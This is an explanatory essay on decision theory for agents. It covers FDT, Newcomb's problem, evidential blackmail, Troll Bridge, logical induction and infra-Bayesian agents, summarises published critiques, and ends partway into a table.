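A low barometer reading is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Pearl's *do* operator formalizes this difference. To calculate the effect of the *causal intervention* do(needle = low), one deletes every arrow into the needle's node, sets the node to "low", and recalculates only what lies downstream of it. The arrow from air pressure to the needle is gone, so the probability of a storm does not change.

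In Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition affects both what it does and what the predictor expects:

```
predisposition → act → payoff
predisposition → prediction → box B → payoff
```

A causal decision theorist intervenes on the act. This deletes the arrow from the predisposition to the act, so the prediction stays as it was and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. An FDT agent uses a graph with the output of its own algorithm in the first position, and intervenes there:

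```
output of the algorithm → act → payoff
output of the algorithm → prediction → box B → payoff
```

Both arrows leave the node that the agent sets, so the act and the prediction change together.

The arrow to the prediction stands for what Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*, a relation broader than ordinary causation. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, even if they have no history in common. If a scribe copies down what one of them shows, the scribe's note depends on the sum too, so causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A coincidental similarity does not involve this dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris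 would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

### The formula, and Newcomb's problem at 99 percent

With quotation marks in place of the paper's underlining, an FDT agent's choice is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a)].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | The agent's probabilities for the quantities in its model |
| G | The graph of what depends on what, including dependence on the outputs of computations |
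| x | What the agent has observed |
| a | A possible output, such as "take one box" |
| "FDT(P, G, x)" | The node for whatever this formula returns when given P, G and x |
| do(…) | The intervention that sets this node to a |
| V | The payoff |
| E[…] | The average payoff, weighted by probability |
| argmaxₐ | The a for which the expression after it is largest |

The formula mentions itself on the right-hand side, but there "FDT(P, G, x)" is only the label of a node. The agent can set that node to each value in turn without knowing its actual value, so the formula is not circular.

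Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and let q be the causal theorist's probability that box B is full.

| Intervention | Probability that box B is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Act = one box | q | $1,000,000q |
| Act = two boxes | q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |
| Output = one box | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Output = two boxes | 0.01 | $11,000 |

The FDT agent takes one box. Its two expected payoffs match those in the evidential calculation because everything that correlates with the act in this problem also depends on the algorithm's output.

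An FDT agent can work out that it will one-box and that box B is therefore almost certainly full, but this does not lead it to take both boxes for the extra $1,000. It evaluates two-boxing by supposing that its algorithm returns "two boxes", which in the graph makes box B almost certainly empty. The comparison does not use the agent's belief about the actual box.

### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use a different problem to separate this method from evidential reasoning. An artificial agent has invested in a company and gives a 0.4 percent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real, reads the agent's code, and predicts perfectly how the agent would respond to a certain message. The message explains the whole scheme and demands $100 million. The researcher sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

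- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the agent will not pay.

When the message arrives, an evidential agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, even though paying does not prevent a scandal.

In the FDT agent's graph, arrows lead from its output to the researcher's prediction and from the prediction to the message, but no arrow leads to the scandal. The probability of the scandal therefore stays at 0.4 percent under either intervention.

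| Output on receiving the message | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Message arrives, $100 million lost | No message, $150 million lost | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | No message, nothing lost | Message arrives, $150 million lost | $0.6 million |

The FDT agent refuses to pay, and so does a causal agent. Yudkowsky and Soares, using a version with termites instead of a scandal, point out that the two agents would disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The causal agent would say that the message would still have come and the damage would have been the same, which means that a perfect predictor would have been wrong, whereas the FDT agent would say that the message would never have arrived.

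An evidential agent that could fix its response before any message came would also refuse, because its expected losses would then be those in the table. So the result in this case depends partly on when the agent takes the message into account. In the *cosmic ray problem*, the two theories disagree without any message. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then needs a $1,000 hospital check. If the agent believes it almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has struck, and its evidential value is $100 − $1,000 = −$900. The evidential agent therefore takes the $1, which confirms its belief. The FDT agent takes the $100, because no arrow leads from its output to the cosmic ray.

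### Choosing a policy

A *policy* assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Soares and Fallenstein use another threat to show the advantage of choosing a policy. A researcher can release a virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and releases it only after predicting that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing. An agent therefore pays if it updates on what it sees before picking an act, and this makes it a target. An agent that compares policies finds that "pay if threatened" costs $100 million and "refuse if threatened" costs nothing, because no threat comes. It then follows the better policy whatever it sees, which is why Wei Dai's theory is called "updateless". The FDT formula has a similar effect, because the observation x determines which node the agent sets and does not change the probabilities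 P. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, but they expect the difference to matter only in some problems with several agents.

An agent that chooses policies still needs to intervene on the output of its algorithm. Suppose the researcher predicts from a copy of the agent's original code. A causal agent that chooses a policy regards the copy as a separate process that it cannot affect, so it still pays.

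### Drawing the graph

All these calculations start from a finished graph. Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody has a general procedure for constructing the graph from a description of the world, or a general account of how changing one computation's output should affect the outputs of others.

A detailed physical description lists transistors or molecules, not algorithms. To use such a description, the agent must group some of these parts into a single node and separate the algorithm from the machine that runs it. Causal decision theory has a milder form of this problem, since it needs a single node for the act. Even that node can leave out something important, for instance if some choices take so much computation that the machine overheats.

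The agent must also recognise differently written or disguised copies of its algorithm. Slepnev's agent can sometimes do this by proof, but a graphical agent needs a graph that already contains the arrow to the copy, and the theory does not include a way to find that arrow.

Detecting every exact copy would still not be enough. Suppose the opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma does the same as the agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The right graph seems to have two arrows into the opponent's act, one from the agent's algorithm and one from a random variable. With the same payoffs as in the earlier game between identical programs, the graph gives:

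- Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent should cooperate. If it omits the arrow leading from its own algorithm, defecting looks better by 1. If it includes the arrow but puts the rate of agreement below 75 percent, defecting is also better. The recommendation depends on whether the link exists and how strong it is. If an opponent relies on a rough model of the agent, its code may not refer to the agent's algorithm at all.

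Pearl explains how to learn a graph's causal arrows from observation and experiment, but no experiment can change the sum of 6,288 + 1,048. Yudkowsky and Soares considered an operator that would take any logical sentence and describe the situation in which it is true, but they could not define one, so their formula takes the graph as an input. They say that how to infer subjunctive dependence is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

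### Whether the gap is only technical

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They argue in part that mathematicians already reason well from conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. An FDT agent also only needs to know how things like a predictor's forecast would change with its output, which is easier than evaluating every impossible supposition. People already do this reasonably well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

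Unlike a mathematician, who stops supposing that a conjecture is false on reaching a contradiction, an FDT agent must be able to keep supposing that its algorithm returns one output even after proving that it returns another.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that philosophers have no good model of supposing impossible things and that the missing details affect what FDT recommends. While supposing a different output, the agent should presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic entails the actual output, so the agent would be certain of some premises and reject what follows from them, which breaks the laws of probability. The probabilities after the intervention obey these laws in a small graph like the one for Newcomb's problem, but not when the model also includes the arithmetic that determines the output.

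Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT inherits a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler rules about preference and belief. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that, under a supposition, the agent's probabilities stay coherent and the supposed act takes place. The second assumption can fail in a blackmail case, where supposing that FDT recommends refusing makes it likely that no threat arrives and the agent never refuses anything.

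Schwarz also asks whether FDT's output in a different problem would have stayed the same if FDT had returned something else in this one. If not, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of another act in a different problem. Schwarz suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses this" instead, which is possible because such agents could exist.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that without an account of subjunctive dependence FDT is a "promissory note", even for the problems that motivate it. Suppose a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. The predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm, so on the most natural reading of FDT, the prediction and the choice are merely correlated, and an agent following FDT takes both boxes. Abram Demski, who has written in support of such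 theories, suggested accepting that result. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of the original motivation for FDT, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

Many cases fall between these statistics and a full simulation. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in the predictor's workings could turn a correlation that is irrelevant under FDT into a dependence that matters. A link that strengthened gradually, like the 80 percent match, would make the change less abrupt, but this would still require a way to measure the link's strength.

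MacAskill also denies that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. Imagine a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. If the sign means the same on both calculators, they compute different functions. If it means the opposite on the foreign one, they compute the same function and differ only in notation. If any consistent translation counted, there would be too many copies of the agent's algorithm. Some part of the US economy might match the algorithm under some translation, and the agent would then have to suppose that this part of the economy changes with its choice. The world programs in earlier sections avoid this question because their code fixes what each number means, but a physical predictor does not come with such code.

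In a reply under MacAskill's post, Demski says that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories and that its vagueness was partly deliberate. Demski thinks the indeterminacy also affects rival theories once agents are programs that can prove things about their own actions. That may be right, but it doesn't settle the case of the Scots and the English. A complete procedure for drawing graphs would have to either include an arrow from the choice to the prediction in that case or leave it out. The two sides disagree about which is correct, so at least part of the gap is philosophical.

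### Whether FDT agents do better

The main argument for FDT is that its followers end up better off. MacAskill's *Bomb* example challenges this. Someone faces two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn to death anyone who takes that box, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the person and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases and, according to a note, predicted "Right".

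According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left. If the algorithm's output were "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and there would be no bomb. Setting the output to "Right" costs a certain $100, while setting it to "Left" brings death with probability 10⁻²⁴, so Left is better unless death is worse than losing $10²⁶. But the person can see the bomb, and MacAskill proposes the principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one.

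Demski replies that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that a policy should be judged by its average result across all the cases that procedure can produce. UDT uses this standard, under which the best policy has the highest expected payoff according to the probabilities the agent had before observing anything. By that standard, choosing Left is correct, and the person who burns is a rare case in which a good policy turns out badly. MacAskill objects that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but finds that they prefer hummus should not order by the earlier expectation. Demski answers that, even by the earlier probabilities, the best policy is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer.

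Another commenter points out that the example does not specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb in Left, it would have taken Left, so a note predicting "Right" must be the predictor's one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. In that case, the prediction does not depend on what the person does on seeing a bomb, so UDT also recommends Right.

Schwarz similarly objects that someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should pay, since avoiding the blackmail is no longer an option. Among people who face the threat, those who pay do better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the threats they never receive. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent might count those threats, but suggests that the engineer could instead build a vengeful causal agent, which would refuse because it wanted to.

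FDT's supposition also covers choices made before the agent was born. In Schwarz's *Procreation* case, a person knows they would be miserable with children and believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Had FDT recommended against children, the person would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A causal agent in the same position stays childless and has a better life. A commenter under *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* replies that agents who do well will procreate in this case, and complains that critics usually rely on outcomes with probability zero. Schwarz answered a similar complaint by saying that the predictions in these examples are fallible, so the outcomes are possible.

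Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to *fair* problems, in which the payoff depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand, but they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz notes that a causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair by this standard, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. So comparing winnings can't settle the dispute, because the comparison relies on the disputed idea of what depends on a choice.

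### Two analyses from 2026

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) measures performance without supposing anything impossible. It uses *structural equations*, which state how each quantity results from its causes and from random factors. The prediction comes before the act, so no arrow leads from the act to the prediction. But an arrow may lead to the prediction from the agent's decision theory, since a predictor might observe things the theory affects, such as eye movements or brain activity. People can adopt different theories, so intervening on this node is an ordinary possibility.

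Sjölander takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one decision theory, for example through education. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises if people follow causal instead of evidential decision theory. Causal agents gain the $1,000 in the transparent box but lose $1,000,000 × Δ on average from box B, so they do better only if Δ is below 0.001.

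The evidential calculation uses the same threshold but applies it to a correlation. It favours one-boxing if the probability of a two-boxing forecast is more than 0.001 higher for two-boxers than for one-boxers. A predictor that is equally accurate for both groups meets this condition if its accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent. Sjölander's Δ measures an effect, which the predictor's accuracy does not determine. A predictor that relies on age and education might be accurate in the existing population, but its forecasts would not change if everyone learned a new theory. Δ would then be 0, and causal agents would earn $1,000 more than evidential agents. If the forecasts changed with the theory and stayed 99 percent accurate, Δ would be 0.98, and causal agents would average $11,000 while evidential agents averaged $990,000.

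These figures compare theories rather than acts, so a causal theorist can agree that the policy-maker should teach one-boxing in the second case and still hold that each person facing filled boxes gains by taking both. MacAskill similarly recommends separating the best act from the best kind of agent to be.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends two-boxing by describing predictors that someone could build. They sort people into categories and forecast that each person will do what their category usually does. This is Newcomb's problem only if nothing a participant knows changes the chance that the forecast is right, given the choice made. Neal criticises an example in which the predictor asks a participant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If she is one, and knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can infer before choosing that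 the opaque box is empty.

A new student who does not know her classmates' views, and who considers herself typical, may actually face Newcomb's problem. Her choice is evidence of what students like her do, and therefore of what the predictor forecast. But her choice does not affect the forecast, and the predictor has not reproduced her reasoning. Neal concludes that she should take both boxes, even if the predictor is accurate enough for evidential decision theory to recommend taking only one.

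Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of people would require simulating their thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. If the simulation is conscious, a participant can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulated one, and Neal holds that even causal decision theory then recommends taking only one box. Suppose, for example, that both possibilities are equally likely and that the simulated person wants the real one to get the money. One-boxing then has an even chance of causing the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box, an average gain of $500,000, and an even chance of giving up $1,000, an average loss of $500.

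If MacAskill is right about the Scots and the English, FDT gives the same advice as Neal in both situations. The two can still disagree when the agent is a program, because a predictor that has the code may be able to prove what the program returns without running it. Then there is no simulated agent, so Neal's argument gives a causal agent no reason to take one box. An FDT agent takes one box if its graph has an arrow from its output to what the predictor proves.

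## Probabilities for one's own action

An agent with neither a graph nor a proof can still estimate what its options pay. It can assign probabilities to logical facts, including what its own program returns, and calculate its average payoff given each output:

E[U() | A()=a] = Σᵤ u × P(A()=a and U()=u) / P(A()=a)

This is evidential decision theory applied to the agent's own code. A() and U() are fixed programs, so the agent is unsure about them only because it has not yet worked out what they return. This is called *logical uncertainty*. Demski and colleagues read the condition A()=a as the sentence "I do a" in the agent's own language. If the agent doesn't yet know what it will do, that sentence is neither a contradiction nor a tautology.

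Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs P(), a copy of A() so well disguised that the agent cannot prove the two equivalent. A proof-based agent then has no payoff claims to compare. An agent that gives 90 percent probability to P() matching A(), whichever action A() returns, can calculate:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

It takes one box.

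### Actions the agent does not expect to take

The formula gives 0/0, as in the first section, for any action that the agent is certain not to take. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so an agent that followed it perfectly and knew its own code would always know its action in advance. Demski and Garrabrant note that dropping the assumption of perfect logical knowledge doesn't remove the problem, because a more limited agent may still work out what it will do.

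A small positive probability makes the value defined but not necessarily sensible. In a made-up version of the five-and-ten problem, the agent has these beliefs:

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| It takes the $5 and gets $5 | 99.9% |
| It takes the $10 and gets nothing | 0.09% |
| It takes the $10 and gets $10 | 0.01% |

The agent's expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is 0.0001 × $10 / 0.001 = $1, so it takes the $5. This $1 estimate is the probabilistic counterpart of a spurious conditional. The agent's predictions are almost perfect, because its mistake concerns an event it gives a probability of 0.001. It never takes the $10, so it never discovers the mistake. If the probability of taking the $10 were exactly zero, any belief about the payoff from taking it would fit the agent's other beliefs equally well.

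Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why it does not help much to reply, as people often do, that no agent can be certain of its action because its hardware might fail. First, an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious proof within that 95 percent. Second, if only a hardware fault could make the agent take some action, the value conditional on that action measures how well the agent does with faulty hardware, as in the cosmic ray problem.

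### A small chance of acting at random

The chicken rule keeps a proof-based agent from ruling out any of its actions. *Troll Bridge* places it at the start of a series of similar rules:

| Rule | When the agent takes action a |
|---|---|
| Chicken rule for proofs | PA proves that it does not take a |
| Chicken rule for probabilities | It gives a probability zero |
| Chicken rule with a threshold | It gives a probability below some small number ε |
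| Random exploration | A random device selects a, which happens with a small probability |

The rule for probabilities keeps every conditional value defined. The threshold and random exploration also give the agent experience of every action. If an agent faces the five-and-ten problem 1,000 times and chooses by coin flip in 1 percent of the rounds, it takes the $10 about five times even if it starts out preferring the $5. It gets $10 each time, so it can correct its estimate.

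Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat the exploration rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds.

Newcomb's problem is harder because both the agent and the predictor's copy of it might act at random. In a discussion under one of Slepnev's posts, a commenter suggested that a small chance of changing its mind would protect an agent from spurious proofs. Someone replied by asking how many independent sources of randomness the world program contains. For example, the agent and the copy might each follow a coin toss instead of their reasoning 1 percent of the time, and the agent might judge each action by its payoff when the agent's own coin decides.

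| | Agent's coin picks one box | Agent's coin picks two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs use the same coin | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Separate coins, reasoning favours one box | $995,000 | $996,000 |
| Separate coins, reasoning favours two boxes | $5,000 | $6,000 |

With a shared coin, the agent correctly concludes that it should take one box. But whoever wrote the world program had to put the same coin in both places, which gives the agent the locations of its copies, and finding them was the difficult part of the problem.

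If the agent and its copy flip separate coins, the agent's coin has no effect on the copy. The copy one-boxes with probability 0.995 if their shared reasoning favours one box and 0.005 if it favours two, so two-boxing looks better by $1,000 in both cases. The agent therefore settles on two boxes and averages about $6,000, though it could have averaged about $995,000 by settling on one.

The agent could instead condition on its action, without asking whether the coin decided it. If it thinks its reasoning is equally likely to favour either option, then taking one box is strong evidence that the copy does too. The expected payoff is then $990,050 for one-boxing and $10,950 for two-boxing. The correlation between the two actions comes from the agent's uncertainty about its own reasoning, not from the coins, and it disappears as the agent becomes sure of what its reasoning favours.

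The commenter objected that every real machine has some randomness of its own, so a theory that can't handle independent randomness is useless. The reply was that proof-based agents can handle it, because the code's output is still a logical fact and remains correlated with what both machines do, even if each occasionally malfunctions.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration when nobody has copied it. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that occasionally explores applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A single random theft may go well for the agent, since the interviewer could not have predicted it and may see no point in punishing it, but an agent whose policy is to steal would never get the job. By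 exploring, the agent learns what happens when it steals unpredictably, but it needs to know what would happen if stealing were its considered choice.

Some actions are also too dangerous to try even once. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. The post favors an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the risk.

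### Prices for sentences

So far, the agent's probabilities have had no specified source. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all sentences of a formal language, such as the language of PA, and improves them over time. Some of these sentences are about the results of long computations, and some are about the algorithm's own probabilities.

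The algorithm works like a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price serves as the sentence's probability. Suppose shares in "A() returns 1" cost $0.60 and shares in "A() returns 2" cost $0.50, although A() must return exactly one of these. A trader can sell one of each for $1.10 and later pay out only $1, for a guaranteed profit of $0.10. Such trades push the prices towards a total of $1.

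A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that nobody should accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. It assumes a bookmaker who sees every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs, and no real reasoner can always avoid losing bets against such a bookmaker. *Logical induction* therefore requires only that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from the market while risking a limited amount. The prices must eventually reflect every pattern that an efficient program could exploit. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches $0.10.

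The guarantee applies only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues warn that early prices can be almost anything. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the conditional prices lead to good decisions.

### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, which retells Eisenstat's counterexample about proof length, also has a version for an agent whose probabilities fully respect logic. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, staying on the near side is worth 0, and being on the bridge when the troll blows it up is worth −10. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes. It follows these rules in order:

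1. If it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses.
2. If it gives staying probability 0, it stays.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and it stays if they are equal.

The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of rule 1, the chicken rule. PA is sound, so the agent never has occasion to use this rule, and the bridge would seem to be safe. But let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10". PA can carry out the following argument:

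1. Suppose that PA proves X, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of X because PA proves it. Unless crossing has probability 0, its expected payoff is therefore −10, against 0 for staying.
3. The agent did not cross because of rule 3, since staying looked better. It must have crossed because of rule 1.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if PA proves X, then X is true.
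6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The agent is now certain that crossing would bring −10, so it stays.

An agent that weighed the risks would cross if it thought there was only one chance in a thousand that it would do so because of rule 1, since crossing would then be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. The Troll Bridge agent doesn't weigh the risks, because X makes it certain that crossing would bring the worst outcome. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001. A proof-based agent's refusal is easier to defend, since that agent has no way to weigh a small risk that PA is inconsistent.

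The argument fails if the agent crosses when the two payoffs are equal, but it works again if the troll also punishes crossing because of a tie.

*Troll Bridge* compares the case to the *smoking lesion*, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. A lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. The agent at the bridge likewise refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign that its reasoning was faulty. In both cases, the agent evaluates an action by adding it to what it knows, as if it had observed itself acting.

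An agent that explores will sometimes cross, but this experience doesn't solve the problem. In the version for these agents, the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. If PA proved that crossing brings −10 in some round, the agent would cross in that round only by exploring or because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge in either case. Löb's theorem then applies as before. According to the post, an agent that explores and uses logical induction may cross for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops.

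An agent that learns only from rewards, without reasoning about proofs, can do better. If it starts out expecting crossing to go well, it crosses deliberately, gets 10 and keeps crossing. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring, sets off the explosion each time and learns not to cross. The outcome depends on its starting beliefs, whereas the agent that respects logic refuses to cross regardless of what it believed at the start.

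### What each escape gives up

If the agent dropped the chicken rule and random exploration, the troll would have nothing to punish, but the agent would lose its protection against spurious proofs and undefined values. *Troll Bridge* rejects this option because spurious proofs arise in many more situations than trolls do.

The agent could also stop thinking before it finds the proof. A commenter on the post proposed an agent that can drop a line of thought, or return to an earlier state of belief, when continuing looks harmful. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still unreliable. This approach gives up the assumption that more reasoning is better, and requires the agent to judge which thoughts to avoid before it has had them.

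*passing troll bridge* changes how quickly a proof affects belief. In this version, a safe crossing is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5, an explosion is worth 0, and the troll punishes only exploration. In a standard logical inductor, once a sentence has a proof, a trader can buy as many shares in it as it likes without risk. That trader can overwhelm all those betting against the sentence, so the agent comes to believe it, as step 2 of the argument requires.

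The modified market limits each trader's bets according to that trader's wealth. It includes a rich trader, the "enforcer", that buys shares in "crossing succeeds", conditional on crossing, whenever they cost less than $0.51. As long as the enforcer has money, it keeps the price above $0.505, so crossing looks better than staying and the agent crosses. Traders who bet against the enforcer usually lose, because the bridge survives except when the agent explores. Since the agent would cross even if a proof of disaster appeared, PA can no longer prove that such a proof would make its own conclusion true.

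The post calls this solution "horribly hacky". The solution assumes that news about crossings reaches the market without bias, and it relies on a result about gamblers going broke that the post conjectures but does not prove. Some efficient traders can exploit the modified market, so the market is not strictly a logical inductor, although the post argues that it keeps all the good properties proved in the original paper. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that this kind of escape is unprincipled, because tying the agent's beliefs more closely to logic would improve its beliefs but worsen its decisions.

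That post would instead have the agent choose by its separate "if", which doesn't have to follow proofs. Suppose this "if" values crossing at 10 and staying at 0. If PA proved X, the conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but the value given by the separate "if" could stay at 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looked good, and the troll would do nothing. Step 3 fails, so PA doesn't prove X. In reality, the conditional expectation for crossing can then also be 10.

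The post argues that the two values need to agree in reality because a bookmaker could otherwise construct bets on which the agent is certain to lose. But the separate "if" doesn't force them to agree. The post illustrates this with a repeated Newcomb's problem that has a perfect predictor, $1 in the transparent box, and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box.

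| Hypothesis | One box pays | Two boxes pay |
|---|---|---|
| Physical: the contents are independent of the choice | $10p | $1 + $10p |
| Logical: the contents match the choice | $10 | $1 |

When p is 0.5, the physical hypothesis predicts $5 for one-boxing and $6 for two-boxing, while the logical hypothesis predicts $10 and $1. The logical hypothesis correctly predicts the payoff of whichever action the agent takes, but the agent may not learn to trust it, because the market also contains bets about the action not taken. If the agent takes one box and gets $10, the physical hypothesis implies that two-boxing would have paid $11. Nothing the agent observes can refute this, so traders who bet on $1 probably lose their money. The agent can then keep believing the physical hypothesis and taking both boxes.

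*Conditional bets* would avoid this, because the market refunds a bet about two-boxing if the agent takes one box. The logical hypothesis then wins every bet that is not refunded. But one normally builds a conditional bet from bets on "the agent crosses and gets u" and on "the agent crosses", which makes its price the ratio in the formula at the start of this section. A proof of X fixes that ratio, so the troll's argument applies again. The post therefore looks for conditional bets whose prices need not follow proofs, but it does not construct them. Using such bets would mean giving up the ratio as the rule for conditional probability, and the agent would probably still need the chicken rule.

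One could also accept that agents which reason logically will refuse to cross. *Troll Bridge* allows that the problem may be too hard. Accepting the refusal means giving up the judgement that the agent could cross safely, which is what made the example troubling.

### A predictor that reads the agent's probabilities

The troll reacts to the reason for an action. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, considers a predictor that reacts to how likely the agent thinks the action is. He separates the part of the agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides. The belief-forming part gives every option a positive probability, so the expected payoff conditional on each option is defined. Hoang calls a choice *counterfactually bad* if, under these probabilities, the expected payoff conditional on some other option is higher.

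Hoang's first theorem states that, for any number n of options, there is a problem in which every such agent must give a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to making a counterfactually bad choice. The proof uses n closed boxes:

1. The agent's probabilities for taking the different boxes add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/n or less.
2. The predictor knows these probabilities. It puts a reward of 1 in the first box with a probability of at most 1/n and leaves the others empty.
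3. The agent knows the predictor's rule, so it knows which box is full. Taking any other box is counterfactually bad.
4. The agent gives the full box a probability of at most 1/n, so it gives the bad choices at least 1 − 1/n.

With ten boxes, the agent must be at least 90 percent sure that it won't take the full box. Resolving to take the full box doesn't help, because that would raise the probability of taking that box above 1/n, and the predictor would fill another one. The result still holds approximately if the agent is only nearly certain that the predictor knows its probabilities.

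Hoang concludes that choosing the option with the highest conditional payoff is a property that a decision procedure may have in some problems and lack in others, not an algorithm that one can always follow. The theorem doesn't count against conditioning in Newcomb's problem, where the payoff depends on what the agent does, not on how likely it thought it was to do it. It also doesn't apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, because AIXI's framework assumes that the expected reward for an action is independent of the probability AIXI gives to taking it. Hoang finds that assumption unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world, where others can study it.

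For Newcomb's problem, Hoang assumes that the predictor has all the agent's information and perhaps more. The predictor estimates the probability that the agent will take one box, then fills the opaque box with that probability. The table shows what happens if the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two, and that the predictor is equally likely to have made either of two estimates.

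| Predictor's possible estimates | One box is worth | Two boxes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every case | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.49 or 0.51 | $500,200 | $500,800 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| 0 or 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the third row, given that the agent takes one box, the predictor's estimate was 0.9 with probability 0.9 and 0.1 with probability 0.1, so the box is full with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In the first row, the predictor knows nothing that the agent doesn't, so the choice is no evidence about what is in the box, and two-boxing has the higher expected payoff. Conditioning therefore recommends one-boxing only if the agent expects the predictor to know sufficiently more about the agent's choice than the agent does.

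### Planning for the worst case

A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about the world a probability and averages over the hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that can also keep a set of hypotheses without giving them probabilities. This agent values a policy by its average payoff under the least favourable hypothesis in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest value.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent stores each hypothesis as a probability distribution μ over histories, a weight λ and a fixed amount b, and values a payoff function f at λ × E_μ[f] + b. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds the payoff it expected from them to b. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan that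 looked best at the start.

With a single hypothesis of this form, the infra-Bayesian agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent on four test problems. The two agents behaved differently when choosing repeatedly between two levers, one that yields 1 with probability 0.7 and one that yields 1 with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also has some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The baseline Bayesian agents do, and they always take the action with the highest expected payoff. *Regret* is how much less an agent expects to receive than it would under the best policy.

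| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
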